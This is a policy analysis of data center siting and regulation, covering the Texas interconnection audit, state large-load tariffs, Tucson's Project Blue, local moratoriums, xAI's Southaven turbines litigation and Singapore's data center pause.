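On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit every data center request and paused new connections until they finished. Projects that failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). As of September, ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aimed to finish by December.

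BloombergNEF analysts estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300,000 per megawatt, six times the Batch Zero security. A similar delay would cost our 500-megawatt campus up to $150 million. If timely power is worth that much to the developer, a second request is worth the risk of $25 million in security, but a third is not. Security at the Texas level might therefore reduce duplicate requests without eliminating them.

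### Why developers choose Texas

Texas's Senate Bill 6 has no equivalent of Ohio's 12-year minimum bill, so a company unsure how much power it will need takes less risk in Texas. But a developer looking only for a lenient regulator would have reason to hesitate, because Texas also requires developers to accept power cuts in an emergency, post heavy financial security and disclose rival sites. Since August, they have also known that the governor can halt every connection at once, a power nobody in PJM has over data centers.

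Faster access to power is a more convincing explanation. About 23 gigawatts of new generation joined ERCOT's grid between 2024 and 2025, while PJM, a larger system, has struggled to replace the plants its members retired. Texas can also change its rules quickly. The commission approved Batch Zero 16 days after ERCOT's board did, while PJM asked FERC to rule on PJM's study reforms within 120 days. The size of the queue is weak evidence of speed, since most of its entries cost nothing and fewer than 2 percent of the megawatts are connected.

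Land and natural gas matter most to developers that are not waiting for the grid. Enverus counted 23 projects in Texas, with about 12 gigawatts of demand, that had bypassed the queue by generating power on site. This is easier in Texas than in most places because it produces more gas than any other state. Generating on site avoids both the grid's rules and its delays, so either could be the motive, as with Amazon at Susquehanna. Speed is more likely, given the cost of waiting. Tax exemptions may matter too, but they differ among states for reasons unrelated to the grid.

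The pause will provide better evidence. If developers withdraw from Texas because of it and refile in other states, that will show a change of rules can move real projects. If they stay and answer the survey, Texas's advantages probably outweigh the burden of its rules.

### Seventy-seven tariffs and a model that binds nobody

Ohio and Texas are part of a rapid spread of special terms for large electricity customers. A database run by the North Carolina Clean Energy Technology Center and the Smart Electric Power Alliance listed 77 tariffs and service rules for large loads on March 31, 2026, from 60 utilities in 36 states. *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026) reports that state regulators had approved 51 of them and had yet to decide on 26. Regulators approved 29 such tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years combined.

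Some states now want to set terms for all their utilities instead of waiting for each one to propose its own. On April 30, 2026, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission adopted a model tariff, which it describes as guidelines, in *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026). The tariff covers customers of at least 50 megawatts, or nearby customers that together reach 100. A utility can still ask the commission to approve different terms.

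Two utilities, PPL and FirstEnergy, asked for a threshold of 200 megawatts, which would have covered fewer customers. PPL argued that Pennsylvania's utilities do not build power plants for their customers, so they risk less if a data center never arrives, and that a low threshold could discourage ordinary industry. The state's consumer advocate wanted 25 megawatts. The commission kept 50 and let utilities decide whether to apply the terms to smaller customers. The advocate had warned that this discretion would create a "patchwork" and could tempt utilities to offer easier terms. The commission also postponed a plan to make utilities report regularly on their large customers, which would have helped it see whether utilities were offering easier terms.

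The table compares Pennsylvania's model with AEP Ohio's tariff and with proposals from Kentucky Power and from Dominion, Virginia's largest utility. Kentucky Public Service Commission documents describe Kentucky Power's proposal, and the research institute EPRI summarizes the one Dominion made in its 2025 rate case.

| | Applies from | Contract | Minimum bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | Above 25 MW, data centers only | Ramp-up of up to 4 years, plus 8 | Up to 85 percent of reserved capacity |
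| Pennsylvania's model | 50 MW | Ramp-up of 3 to 5 years, plus at least 5 | 80 percent of reserved capacity |
| Dominion, as proposed | 25 MW | 14 years | 85 percent for delivery, 60 percent for generation |
| Kentucky Power, as proposed | 150 MW | 20 years | 90 percent of the customer's highest demand |

States' terms for large customers are converging, including their minimum bills. Our 500-megawatt campus would pay for at least 425 megawatts in Ohio and 400 under Pennsylvania's model, a difference too small to decide where anyone builds. The terms are converging partly because regulators and large customers copy from one another. Ohio's commission cited special tariffs in Idaho, Arkansas and Wyoming, most of them written for cryptocurrency miners, and Walmart presented the Ohio order to Florida regulators within a month.

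Contract lengths and size thresholds still differ widely. Lindemann and Haynes found that nearly all the large-load tariffs approved before 2025 applied from 25 megawatts or less, while about two-thirds of those approved in 2025 started between 50 and 150 megawatts. A 100-megawatt data center would come under AEP Ohio's terms but be too small for Kentucky Power's. Higher thresholds may be meant to attract medium-sized projects, but FirstEnergy gave a different reason, that data centers are getting bigger and utilities do not want to burden ordinary factories.

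The clearest concessions, such as New Hampshire's exemption for off-grid suppliers, help developers avoid depending on the utility. Under a Utah law of March 2025, a customer that expects to need at least 100 megawatts within five years may arrange its own power if Rocky Mountain Power, the local utility, cannot serve it without major upgrades. Developers who find Ohio's contract too demanding would gain more from exemptions like these than from a slightly lower minimum bill in a neighboring state.

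## Tucson's Project Blue and the spread of local moratoriums

State tariffs can make a data center more expensive or slower to connect, but an outright refusal usually comes from a city or county. In August 2025, Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a data center called Project Blue, but the developer, Beale Infrastructure, is building it anyway. Crews have cleared the 290-acre site on the city's southeastern edge and drilled wells. Beale says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

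### A county sale that depended on a city

Pima County owned the land, which lay just outside Tucson's city limits. County staff began discussing a data center with a buyer in 2023 and signed a non-disclosure agreement in June 2024, according to a court complaint summarized in AZ Luminaria's *Project Blue opponents sue Pima County over alleged open meeting law violations* (2026). On June 17, 2025, the county's elected Board of Supervisors upheld the rezoning and agreed to sell the site to a Beale affiliate. The price was $20,875,000, or about $72,000 an acre, according to the complaint itself, *Special Action Complaint* (2026).

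The sale depended on Tucson annexing the site, because Beale wanted city water. Like many large data centers, this one was to cool its computers by evaporating water. The city expected Project Blue to need about 1,910 acre-feet a year once Beale had fully built two sites, the second of them inside the city, according to its *Project Blue* page. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons. The campus would have used drinking water for its first two years or so, then reclaimed water, mostly treated wastewater, from an 18-mile pipeline that Beale promised to pay for.

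In return, the draft agreement required Beale to replace every gallon it used, either by securing new supplies itself or by paying the city about $750 per acre-foot to do so. At 1,910 acre-feet, the charge would be about $1.4 million a year. The agreement also capped each site's water use, set damages for repeated overuse, and let the city shut off the supply if Beale broke the terms. A consultant estimated that Tucson would collect $97 million in taxes from the first phase over ten years.

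This Is Tucson reported that hundreds of residents came to public meetings and that many doubted the city could enforce these terms. In August, the council voted unanimously against annexation.

### How Beale did without the city

The sale contract required annexation, but that condition was there to protect the buyer, Beale. Beale wrote to the county administrator that only Beale could waive the condition and that the rezoning remained valid, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Beale then waived it, so the project could continue after a vote that many observers thought had killed it.

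The developer still needed electricity and a way to cool the building. On August 25, Beale and Tucson Electric Power (TEP), the local utility, asked the Arizona Corporation Commission, a state agency, to approve a special contract for 286 megawatts. The contract did not need the city's approval. It runs for ten years, with minimum monthly bills, a gradual increase in demand over 18 months, and several years' notice before either side can end it.

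A TEP spokesman told AZ Luminaria that the company "has an obligation to serve new customers within our service territory". Andrés Cano, a county supervisor who opposed the project, complained that the filing was "designed to bypass our community's will". Both descriptions are fair, but the duty to serve did not require TEP to promise 286 megawatts by 2028. TEP also had its own reason to want the customer. It had asked for a 14 percent rate increase earlier that year, and it told the commission that Beale's payments toward its fixed costs would help keep rates affordable for everyone else.

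On September 17, Beale Infrastructure announced that it would cool the campus with air, using a closed loop that recirculates the same water. Air cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, but Beale did not ask TEP for any more, so less of the 286 megawatts will reach the computers. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, pointed This Is Tucson to a 2022 comparison of two data centers near Phoenix, in which the air-cooled one was almost 13 percent less energy-efficient. If the difference were similar at Project Blue, the campus would get roughly an eighth less computing from the same power.

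The remaining approvals came in December. On December 2, county supervisors voted down a study of the project's health and water effects, which the county's Board of Health had unanimously recommended. The county's lawyer said there was no time to complete one before the land sale had to close, according to AZ Luminaria's *Pima County rejects health review as Project Blue land sale nears closing* (2025). The next day, the state commission approved the power contract four to one. The land sale closed on December 24.

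By then the county could no longer easily back out. Supervisor Matt Heinz, who supported the project, said the county could justify stopping the sale only if it found evidence of crime or fraud, and that blocking the sale would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*. Lee Ziesche, an opponent, agreed that Beale would probably sue but thought the fight would be worth it.

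### What the refusal changed

The council's vote changed the project's water supply and took away the city's influence over the campus, but left the site, zoning and electricity contract unchanged.

| | Inside the city, as planned | Under county authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Evaporating water | Closed-loop air cooling |
| Water use | About 1,910 acre-feet a year for two sites at full size | 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, by Beale's estimate |
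| Source | City drinking water at first, then reclaimed water | Groundwater from wells on the site |
| Duty to replace the water | Yes, under the city's agreement | None under state groundwater law |
| City's tax revenue from the first phase | $97 million over ten years | None in Beale's revised estimate |
| Power for the first phase | 286 megawatts | 286 megawatts |

The two water figures are not directly comparable because the older one covers two sites. But even if the site outside the city accounted for only half of the 1,910 acre-feet, its expected use fell by more than 95 percent. A council worried about water in a desert could reasonably call that a success. However, opponents also worried about energy use and air quality, and the vote did little to address either.

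The new supply comes from a source Tucson does not control. Arizona's Groundwater Management Act of 1980 restricted new pumping around the state's main cities but preserved many older rights to pump. Owners can sell some of these rights separately from the land, and with the state's approval the buyer can use them at a new well in the same area. A company tied to Beale holds three such rights, which together allow 96.5 acre-feet a year, more than four times what Beale expects to use. Gammage & Burnham's *Project Blue groundwater* (2026) explains that the state water department checks only that the rights are valid and the wells meet its regulations, and does not weigh the project's merits. The firm concludes that annexation, zoning and city water give a local government real tools but "not a complete veto".

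Before Beale revealed its plans, researchers at Arizona State University's Kyl Center for Water Policy had similarly warned in a draft report that when a city refuses to supply a large industrial user, the user may come to the region anyway and pump groundwater. Arizona requires housing developers that depend on groundwater to replenish it, but does not require this of industry. Project Blue will use much less water than the city had planned to sell it, but the water will come from an aquifer instead of treated wastewater.

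Pima County gained some of the influence that Tucson gave up. In a renewed agreement in December 2025, Beale promised the county it would use closed-loop air cooling and secure its water rights through the state. Beale also pledged to match all of the campus's electricity with renewable energy and to spend $15 million on education and other local programs. It said it would put such commitments in writing as far as state law allowed.

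The city's use of its remaining control over water may have worsened dust at the site. In April 2026, Beale's construction contractor obtained a Tucson Water meter and trucked city water to the site to control dust. The city revoked the meter and demanded two acre-feet of water credits. In May, county inspectors cited the contractor for poor dust control and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day. The contractor blamed the city for cutting off its water, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Beale paused site work while the contractor looked for another source.

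The refusal may have had larger commercial effects than legal ones. The Star reported that Amazon withdrew after Beale gave up water cooling, which left the campus without a user. Beale told the state commission it was confident it would find one before opening. The city's page had said the first phase could be running as soon as 2027, but the opening has since been delayed, probably at least in part because of the redesign and the search for a new customer.

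Beale's conduct differs from ordinary jurisdiction shopping because the company first asked to come under the stricter authority. When Tucson refused, Beale kept the site and replaced the one thing it needed from the city. A government that can withhold only one resource loses its influence once a developer finds a substitute, though in this case the substitute reduced Beale's computing capacity and seems to have lost it a major customer.

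### Two lawsuits against the approvals

In January 2026, lawyers for the No Desert Data Center Coalition sued the county under Arizona's open-meeting law. Their case centers on a planning commission hearing on April 30, 2025, for which staff wrote in their report that the land could be developed in "multiple ways" and mentioned a data center once. The lawyers allege that staff were by then far along in negotiating a sale of the land for a data center. They are asking the court to void the rezoning, which is the approval Project Blue needs most, although the supervisors could presumably hold a new hearing with proper notice and vote the same way.

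Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, is challenging the power contract. Under one clause, the rate schedule can change "only upon the mutual agreement" of TEP and Beale. Mayes reads this as letting the companies change rates without the commission's approval, although the state constitution gives the commission exclusive power to set them, the Arizona Daily Star reported. She had asked for a rehearing, but the commission let the request lapse by not acting within 20 days, according to KGUN 9's *ACC lets TEP energy supply agreement with Beale Infrastructure stand*. The commission's staff had found that the contract would not shift costs to other customers.

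Mayes wants the court to send the contract back with instructions to remove the clause, according to her office's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval of Tucson Electric Power*. If she wins, the commission could approve the same 286 megawatts without the clause. Neither suit had stopped construction by December 2026.

Cree (2026), in *Pima County ponders tougher data center rules*, reported that the county might also regulate data centers' cooling systems, noise and distance from neighbors, with a decision due in December 2026. New rules would probably affect later projects more than Project Blue, which already has its zoning and land.

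### Pauses, bans and ballots

Tucson refused one project, but other local governments have stopped accepting or approving any data centers for a set period, usually to give officials time to write permanent rules. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted 54 such moratoriums in July 2026, and other trackers reported higher numbers. Totals depend heavily on whether a tracker includes permanent bans, expired pauses and proposals still awaiting a vote. A county's pause also may not apply inside its cities.

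The United States has about 3,100 counties, so the 54 moratoriums would cover fewer than 2 percent of them even if all were countywide. That share understates the moratoriums' importance to developers, because most counties lack the transmission lines, fiber connections or land that a large campus needs. A moratorium matters much more beside a major substation than in a rural county that no developer has considered.

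CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data center construction on ballots in 10 states on November 3, 2026, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Because the measures took different forms, they can't simply be added to the count of moratoriums.

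Data center opponents in these campaigns cited utility bills as well as water use and air pollution. Blocking one campus does little to keep bills down if the developer builds elsewhere on the same grid. But land use is often the only part of the decision that local voters can influence directly, so they use land-use decisions to object to costs that other authorities control.

New York has gone further, with a statewide moratorium on large data centers. A developer can avoid a county's moratorium by moving to the next county, but avoiding New York's requires leaving the state. That also means dealing with a different grid operator, because New York's covers only that state.

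### Legal limits on local refusals

A moratorium usually exempts projects that already have their approvals. Pima County's supervisors had approved Project Blue's zoning and agreed to sell the land before most residents had heard of the project, so a pause adopted that August would have come after both decisions. Developers therefore have reason to secure approvals early and quietly, and non-disclosure agreements help them do so. The City of Tucson defended such agreements as necessary for any government competing for new employers, but conceded that they had limited what it could tell residents. The city and the county both later changed their policies on these agreements.

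Courts may also require a county to justify a pause. California law allows an emergency moratorium only in response to a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. In September 2026, a judge ruling on Imperial County's emergency moratorium found that the county had not given enough evidence of such a threat (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). This requirement is hard to meet before a data center exists, because much of the harm residents fear, such as higher bills or a falling water table, would develop over years. An ordinary zoning change avoids the emergency test but takes longer, and developers can use the time to file applications.

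Developers also sue, as one did in Lordstown, Ohio. A lawsuit can discourage a small government, even one with a good case, because the developer can usually spend far more on lawyers.

In some states, local governments may lack the power to refuse a data center. Texas counties have no general zoning authority, and state officials have contested the power of Hood and Hill counties to stop data centers. A campus in a Texas city can face a zoning vote, while one just outside the city limits may not need zoning approval. This gives developers a reason unrelated to electricity to build on unincorporated land.

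In 2025, West Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2014, which lets the state certify large data centers and the local power systems that serve them, and bars counties and cities from using zoning or similar ordinances to block certified projects. Residents who object to these projects have to persuade the state instead of local officials, while developers get more predictable permits.

### Do refused projects move next door?

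Critics of moratoriums argue that they only push projects into the next county, so the county that refuses loses the tax revenue but still shares the effects on the regional grid, air or groundwater. Tucson's experience supports part of this argument. The estimates no longer include the $97 million in city taxes, but residents still buy power from the same utility that will serve Project Blue. The campus came under a different local authority without moving.

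Beale's next project looks at first like a clearer case of displacement. David's *New possibility emerges for Project Blue* reports that after Tucson's vote, Project Blue representatives met twice with officials in Marana, a town of 62,000 northwest of the city. By early 2026, another Beale subsidiary had a data center project there. Opponents collected about 2,800 signatures to force a public vote, but the town found that the petitions lacked a legal description of the land. The group behind the petitions then asked to withdraw them. Beale's subsidiary sued the town for not allowing the withdrawal, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

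However, Beale is still building on the original site, so the Marana project did not replace it. Beale may already have had Marana in mind. Before the council voted, the city wrote on its web page that Beale was studying a third site in the metropolitan area, outside the city limits. The Marana campus could be that third site or a substitute for the second, which was to go inside Tucson and share the reclaimed-water pipeline. Only a substitute would count as displacement, and Beale's representatives did not answer the Star's questions about its plans in the town.

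Kunichoff reports that in 2026 the debate over data centers moved to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County, all in southern Arizona. Developers may have turned to these places after Tucson's refusal, but they were looking for sites across the country that year, and several would probably have come to the area anyway.

Pinal County, between Tucson and Phoenix, is a better test of whether refused projects disappear. The developer of the La Osa Energy Center first proposed as many as 59 data center buildings, then cut the plan to 11, with a 500-megawatt gas plant and total demand of up to one gigawatt. It also offered to cap its use of fresh water at 600 acre-feet a year and to pay for its energy infrastructure. The supervisors still rejected the rezoning by four votes to one on August 26, 2026, according to Holland & Hart's *The land use lesson at La Osa Energy Center*. Unlike Project Blue,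 La Osa had no approved county zoning to fall back on. If the developer proposes a similar project in another county, that will be good evidence of displacement, but three months is too short a time to conclude that it has dropped the project.

Supporters of local refusals reply that critics assume a neighboring county will always accept the project. Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, had rejected another data center in 2025 (Deseret News, *Tucson fights back against data center proposal*, 2026), so three local governments in the same part of Arizona refused projects within about a year. Each refusal leaves developers with fewer sites, and the remaining counties can ask for more in exchange for accepting a project.

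This reply holds only under certain conditions. If a developer has ten workable sites in ten counties, and each county independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand. With three sites, it is one in eight. If each county's chance of refusing rises to 80 percent, the chance that all refuse is about 11 percent with ten sites and 51 percent with three. Scattered moratoriums therefore do little to hinder a developer with many options, but they may leave no site for one that needs a particular substation or a quick connection.

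One county's refusal makes others more likely, because residents follow news from neighboring counties and may worry about the same aquifer or utility. This helps opponents keep a project out of a region, but widespread refusals also give developers a stronger reason to ask state legislatures for laws like West Virginia's.

When several local governments refuse projects at once, they can also push them farther away than opponents intended, to places with fewer officials to review them or weaker powers to refuse them. A statewide moratorium pushes projects out of the state by design, since a developer shut out of New York can still apply in Pennsylvania. A proposed national moratorium would also prevent that.

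## xAI on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, split one project between two states, whereas Beale kept its site near Tucson and changed only its water supply. xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, and the gas turbines that power it are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX, another Musk company, acquired xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI.

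Electricity regulators have little authority over such a plant. The Federal Power Act exempts lines whose owner uses all the power, and that exemption would probably cover a private line between two xAI properties, even across a state border. The main approval the turbines need is an air pollution permit, and most of the dispute is about whether they needed one.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

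The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026, and its *Complaint* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the turbines. Much of what it alleges about Southaven comes from emails that xAI's consultants sent to Mississippi regulators.

xAI leased the site of its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in March 2024 and had 16 turbines there by August. It had planned to run the data center entirely on gas, but the computers' pattern of demand damaged the turbines, according to Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, a summary of a CNBC report. The company then bought more power from the Tennessee Valley Authority and kept gas units and batteries as backup. In July 2025, the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, approved 15 turbines.

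xAI bought the Colossus 2 site, also in Memphis, in March 2025. In July, its subsidiary MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, and the first three turbines arrived there on August 1. The number kept growing after the NAACP sued. It had reached 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and at the end of July xAI agreed to remove 69, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*.

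| Place and date | Turbines | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, August 2024 | 16 (about 105 MW) | No permit |
| Memphis, March 2025 | 35 (421 MW) | No permit |
| Memphis, from July 2025 | 15 approved | County permit |
| Southaven, October 2025 | 18 (about 400 MW) | State letter calling them exempt |
| Southaven, December 2025 | 27 (495 MW) | The same letter |
| Southaven, June 2026 | 57 | The same state policy |
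| Southaven, end of July 2026 | 69 | Agreement with the state to remove them all |

### Mobile or stationary

The Clean Air Act is a federal law that state and local agencies mostly carry out. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollution, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it, but a state or county agency decides who needs a permit.

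In an area that officially meets the federal air quality limits, as Southaven's county does, a plant that could emit 250 tons a year or more of a regulated pollutant needs a permit before construction starts. The applicant must show by modeling that the plant will not push the air over the limits, and must install the best available pollution controls. The public can comment on the application. Cars, trucks and other mobile sources follow separate rules, and Mississippi's plan exempts them from these permits. If a gas turbine counts as mobile, its owner can skip the modeling, the required controls and the public comment.

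On July 25, 2025, xAI emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality to say that its plan to run turbines without permits was allowed. The department agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on a flatbed trailer and left within twelve months. The department calls such turbines "temporary-mobile", according to the Mississippi Free Press article *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*.

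The NAACP replies that mounting a power plant on a trailer does not make it a vehicle. The federal standard for gas turbines treats a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". None of the fifteen exemptions in Mississippi's plan covers temporary use. The turbines each weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are about as long as two semi-trailers end to end, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The complaint also states that xAI laid concrete pads under them and fitted 14 with exhaust stacks about three stories high.

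The NAACP has the stronger reading, since the federal definition accounts for turbines on trailers. A company could also easily get around a twelve-month limit on each turbine by replacing every trailer after eleven months, and so run a power plant indefinitely.

### How the agencies treated the same machines

Shelby County and Mississippi both let xAI run turbines without permits, in Memphis for about a year. Shelby County then issued a permit for 15 turbines that capped their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, at 87 tons a year. The NAACP and another group appealed, but the county's air pollution board voted six to one in December 2025 to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to an anonymous timeline, *Wiki/Primary documents*.

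Mississippi went further by putting its exemption in writing before the first turbine arrived. On March 10, 2026, the state's permit board voted unanimously to let xAI build a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines on the same site. The permit did not cover any of the turbines already running there, which were different models.

The two sets of turbines show how much a permit can matter. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year if they ran constantly. The permit limits the permanent plant, which has more than twice the capacity, to 423 tons, or about a tenth as much per megawatt. Much of the gap comes from equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. xAI had installed it on 14 of the 27 turbines, and the NAACP estimates that it or similar controls could cut emissions from the others by 90 percent or more.

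In January 2026, the EPA finished a new rule for gas turbines, which the anonymous timeline describes as closing a loophole for "nonroad engines", a category that includes portable generators. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* says the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, so this is one side's description, but the older federal definition already supported the same conclusion. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) includes thermal images of turbines still running almost two weeks after the EPA's decision.

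The EPA did not enforce its position in Southaven. When the NAACP sued in April, neither the EPA nor Mississippi was taking xAI to court.

### The lawsuit and the federal government's attempt to end it

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters when the government does not. The NAACP asked a federal court in Mississippi to impose penalties and stop the turbines until xAI had permits. In May it asked for an immediate order, arguing that "there is nothing 'mobile' about" the plant, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported. The court set a hearing for August 24 but later postponed it.

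On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing, with a supporting Pentagon declaration, that the plant powered a critical AI data center. One federal agency was thus saying that turbines like these need permits while another was trying to end a suit seeking to require them. In an October brief to the federal appeals court, xAI said that the American military "relies on Grok", the company's AI model, "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

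Judge Debra Brown let the government join the suit but ruled on October 19 that the government could not end the case alone. The Justice Department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it can (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that citizen suits do not usurp the president's power to enforce the law. xAI had argued that it relied on the state's letter. She agreed that the state had "fairly notified" the company of its view but said this did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. If she finds that it did, the letter could still reduce the penalty,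 because courts consider a company's good faith.

The penalties alone would probably not deter a company of this size. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so a year of maximum penalties on all three of the NAACP's claims would come to about $136 million, less than 1 percent of the $20 billion that Mississippi's governor says xAI is investing in the state. An order to shut down the turbines would have been a greater threat, but xAI expects to finish the permanent plant in early 2027 and may no longer need them by the time the court rules. Even if the NAACP wins, xAI will have had more than a year of electricity that it could not have had while waiting for a permit.

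Mississippi has also extended its own deadline. Its July 2026 agreement gives xAI until July 2027 to remove the turbines, according to Webull, an investment platform. At least 18 turbines had been on the site by October 2025, so the state's twelve-month deadline for them fell no later than October 2026. xAI had shut down 11 turbines by the end of August, Bennett (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*.

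### Pollution, jobs and who gets a say

Residents object to the air pollution and the noise. According to the complaint, nine schools and at least ten churches are within three miles of the plant, and ozone readings in the area already exceed the federal standard, although the county officially meets it. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported that Black communities bear most of the burden. About 39 percent of Southaven's residents are Black, as are more than half of those in neighboring Horn Lake. Other residents have filed a proposed class action over the noise, saying it disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their homes.

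Opponents have also appealed the permit for the permanent plant. They cite a study that estimated the health damage from its particle pollution at $30 million to $44 million a year. But Jaricus Whitlock, the state's air division chief, said the state and the EPA agreed that "not a single person around our facilities" would breathe unhealthy levels of pollution, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash*. Both claims concern the permanent plant, which has modern controls, so they provide little information about the temporary turbines, which were dirtier and never went through a permit review.

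Governor Tate Reeves told the court that xAI's investment would bring thousands of jobs and help with electricity rates, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines* that the state also calls the suit a threat to its power to regulate its own environment. Congress did give states the main role in issuing permits, but it also let federal courts enforce the plans that states write, so that a state could not waive the law by reading its own plan loosely.

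The border makes that backstop more important. Smoke from Southaven drifts into Memphis, but Shelby County cannot regulate a plant in Mississippi, and Memphis residents do not elect the officials who can. Mississippi gets the investment but shares the pollution with Tennessee, so it has less reason to be strict. Memphis residents can speak at a Mississippi hearing or sue in federal court, and the NAACP's suit relies partly on its members in Shelby County.

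### Did xAI shop for a regulator?

xAI dealt with two agencies under one federal law, so any advantage in Mississippi came from how the agency applied the law. That advantage is easy to overstate, since Shelby County had also tolerated unpermitted turbines. But by mid-2025 Memphis had become a harder place to repeat the approach. Residents had held large public meetings and written hundreds of letters. The county's cap of 87 tons for 15 turbines was about a twentieth of what the first 27 in Southaven could emit. Mississippi, by contrast, took four days to approve xAI's plan in writing. The rules as applied probably did differ in the company's favor, though Shelby County never ruled on turbines for Colossus 2.

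xAI may also have had a workable alternative, because it had put the turbines for Colossus 1 next to that data center. Whether it could have done the same at Colossus 2 depends on how much land and gas were available there.

The timing fits jurisdiction shopping. xAI bought the Southaven land in the same month that Shelby County issued its permit, and asked Mississippi about the exemption soon after. Only the turbines needed an air permit, so the company could change air regulators without moving the data center. According to the complaint, xAI executive Brent Mayo had told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. The NAACP reads this as a plan to use unpermitted turbines again.

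However, Mayo did not mention Mississippi in that remark, and he could just as well have meant that xAI expected the same approach to work in Memphis. In his July 25 email he called the Southaven land "our property", so xAI had bought it before it received the state's letter, although it may have sounded out officials earlier.

xAI may have chosen the Mississippi site for reasons other than easier permitting. Oladimeji (2026) reported that the site used to hold a Duke Energy power plant, and it is only a mile from Colossus 2. A former power plant site probably has suitable zoning and room for large equipment, and it may already have gas and high-voltage connections. A company in a hurry could have chosen it even if both agencies had applied the same rules. xAI is also building a third data center, Colossus 3, in Southaven, within a mile of the turbines. That suggests Mississippi had more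 to offer than an easy air permit, though tax breaks or friendly officials could explain the choice just as well as land could.

The public record shows that xAI crossed a state line and got a more favorable answer there, but it doesn't show that xAI crossed for that reason. The best evidence would be the company's comparison of sites from the spring of 2025, which the NAACP can request if its suit reaches discovery. An email showing that xAI rejected a site in Memphis because of the county's permit rules would support jurisdiction shopping. A study that ranked the Southaven land first for its gas supply would support the innocent explanation.

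## Singapore's pause on data centers and the building boom in Johor

After Singapore stopped new data centers in 2019, the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, became the fastest-growing place in Southeast Asia to build them. Singapore and Johor have no common regulator, whereas the same federal air pollution law still applied to xAI's turbines when the company put them across a state line.

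### What Singapore stopped and what it let back in

Singapore's government approved 14 data centers on state-owned industrial land in about five years, with a combined capacity of 768 megawatts, up from 307 megawatts in the previous five years. Chan Chun Sing, then minister for trade and industry, gave these figures to parliament in MTI's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). He said the government had paused both the release of state land for data centers and the building of new ones on state land already in use, and had told the industry about the pause in 2019.

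The state owns most of Singapore's industrial land, so it could stop projects without ruling on their electricity supply. No American authority has that much control over an entire region.

The government cited land, water, energy and its climate commitments as reasons for the pause. Data centers used 5.3 percent of Singapore's electricity in 2019 and about 7 percent in 2020, according to the communications ministry, MCI (2021). In January 2022, the trade ministry said in its *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (MTI, 2022) that the review was over, that Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts of data centers, and that it would be "more selective" from then on.

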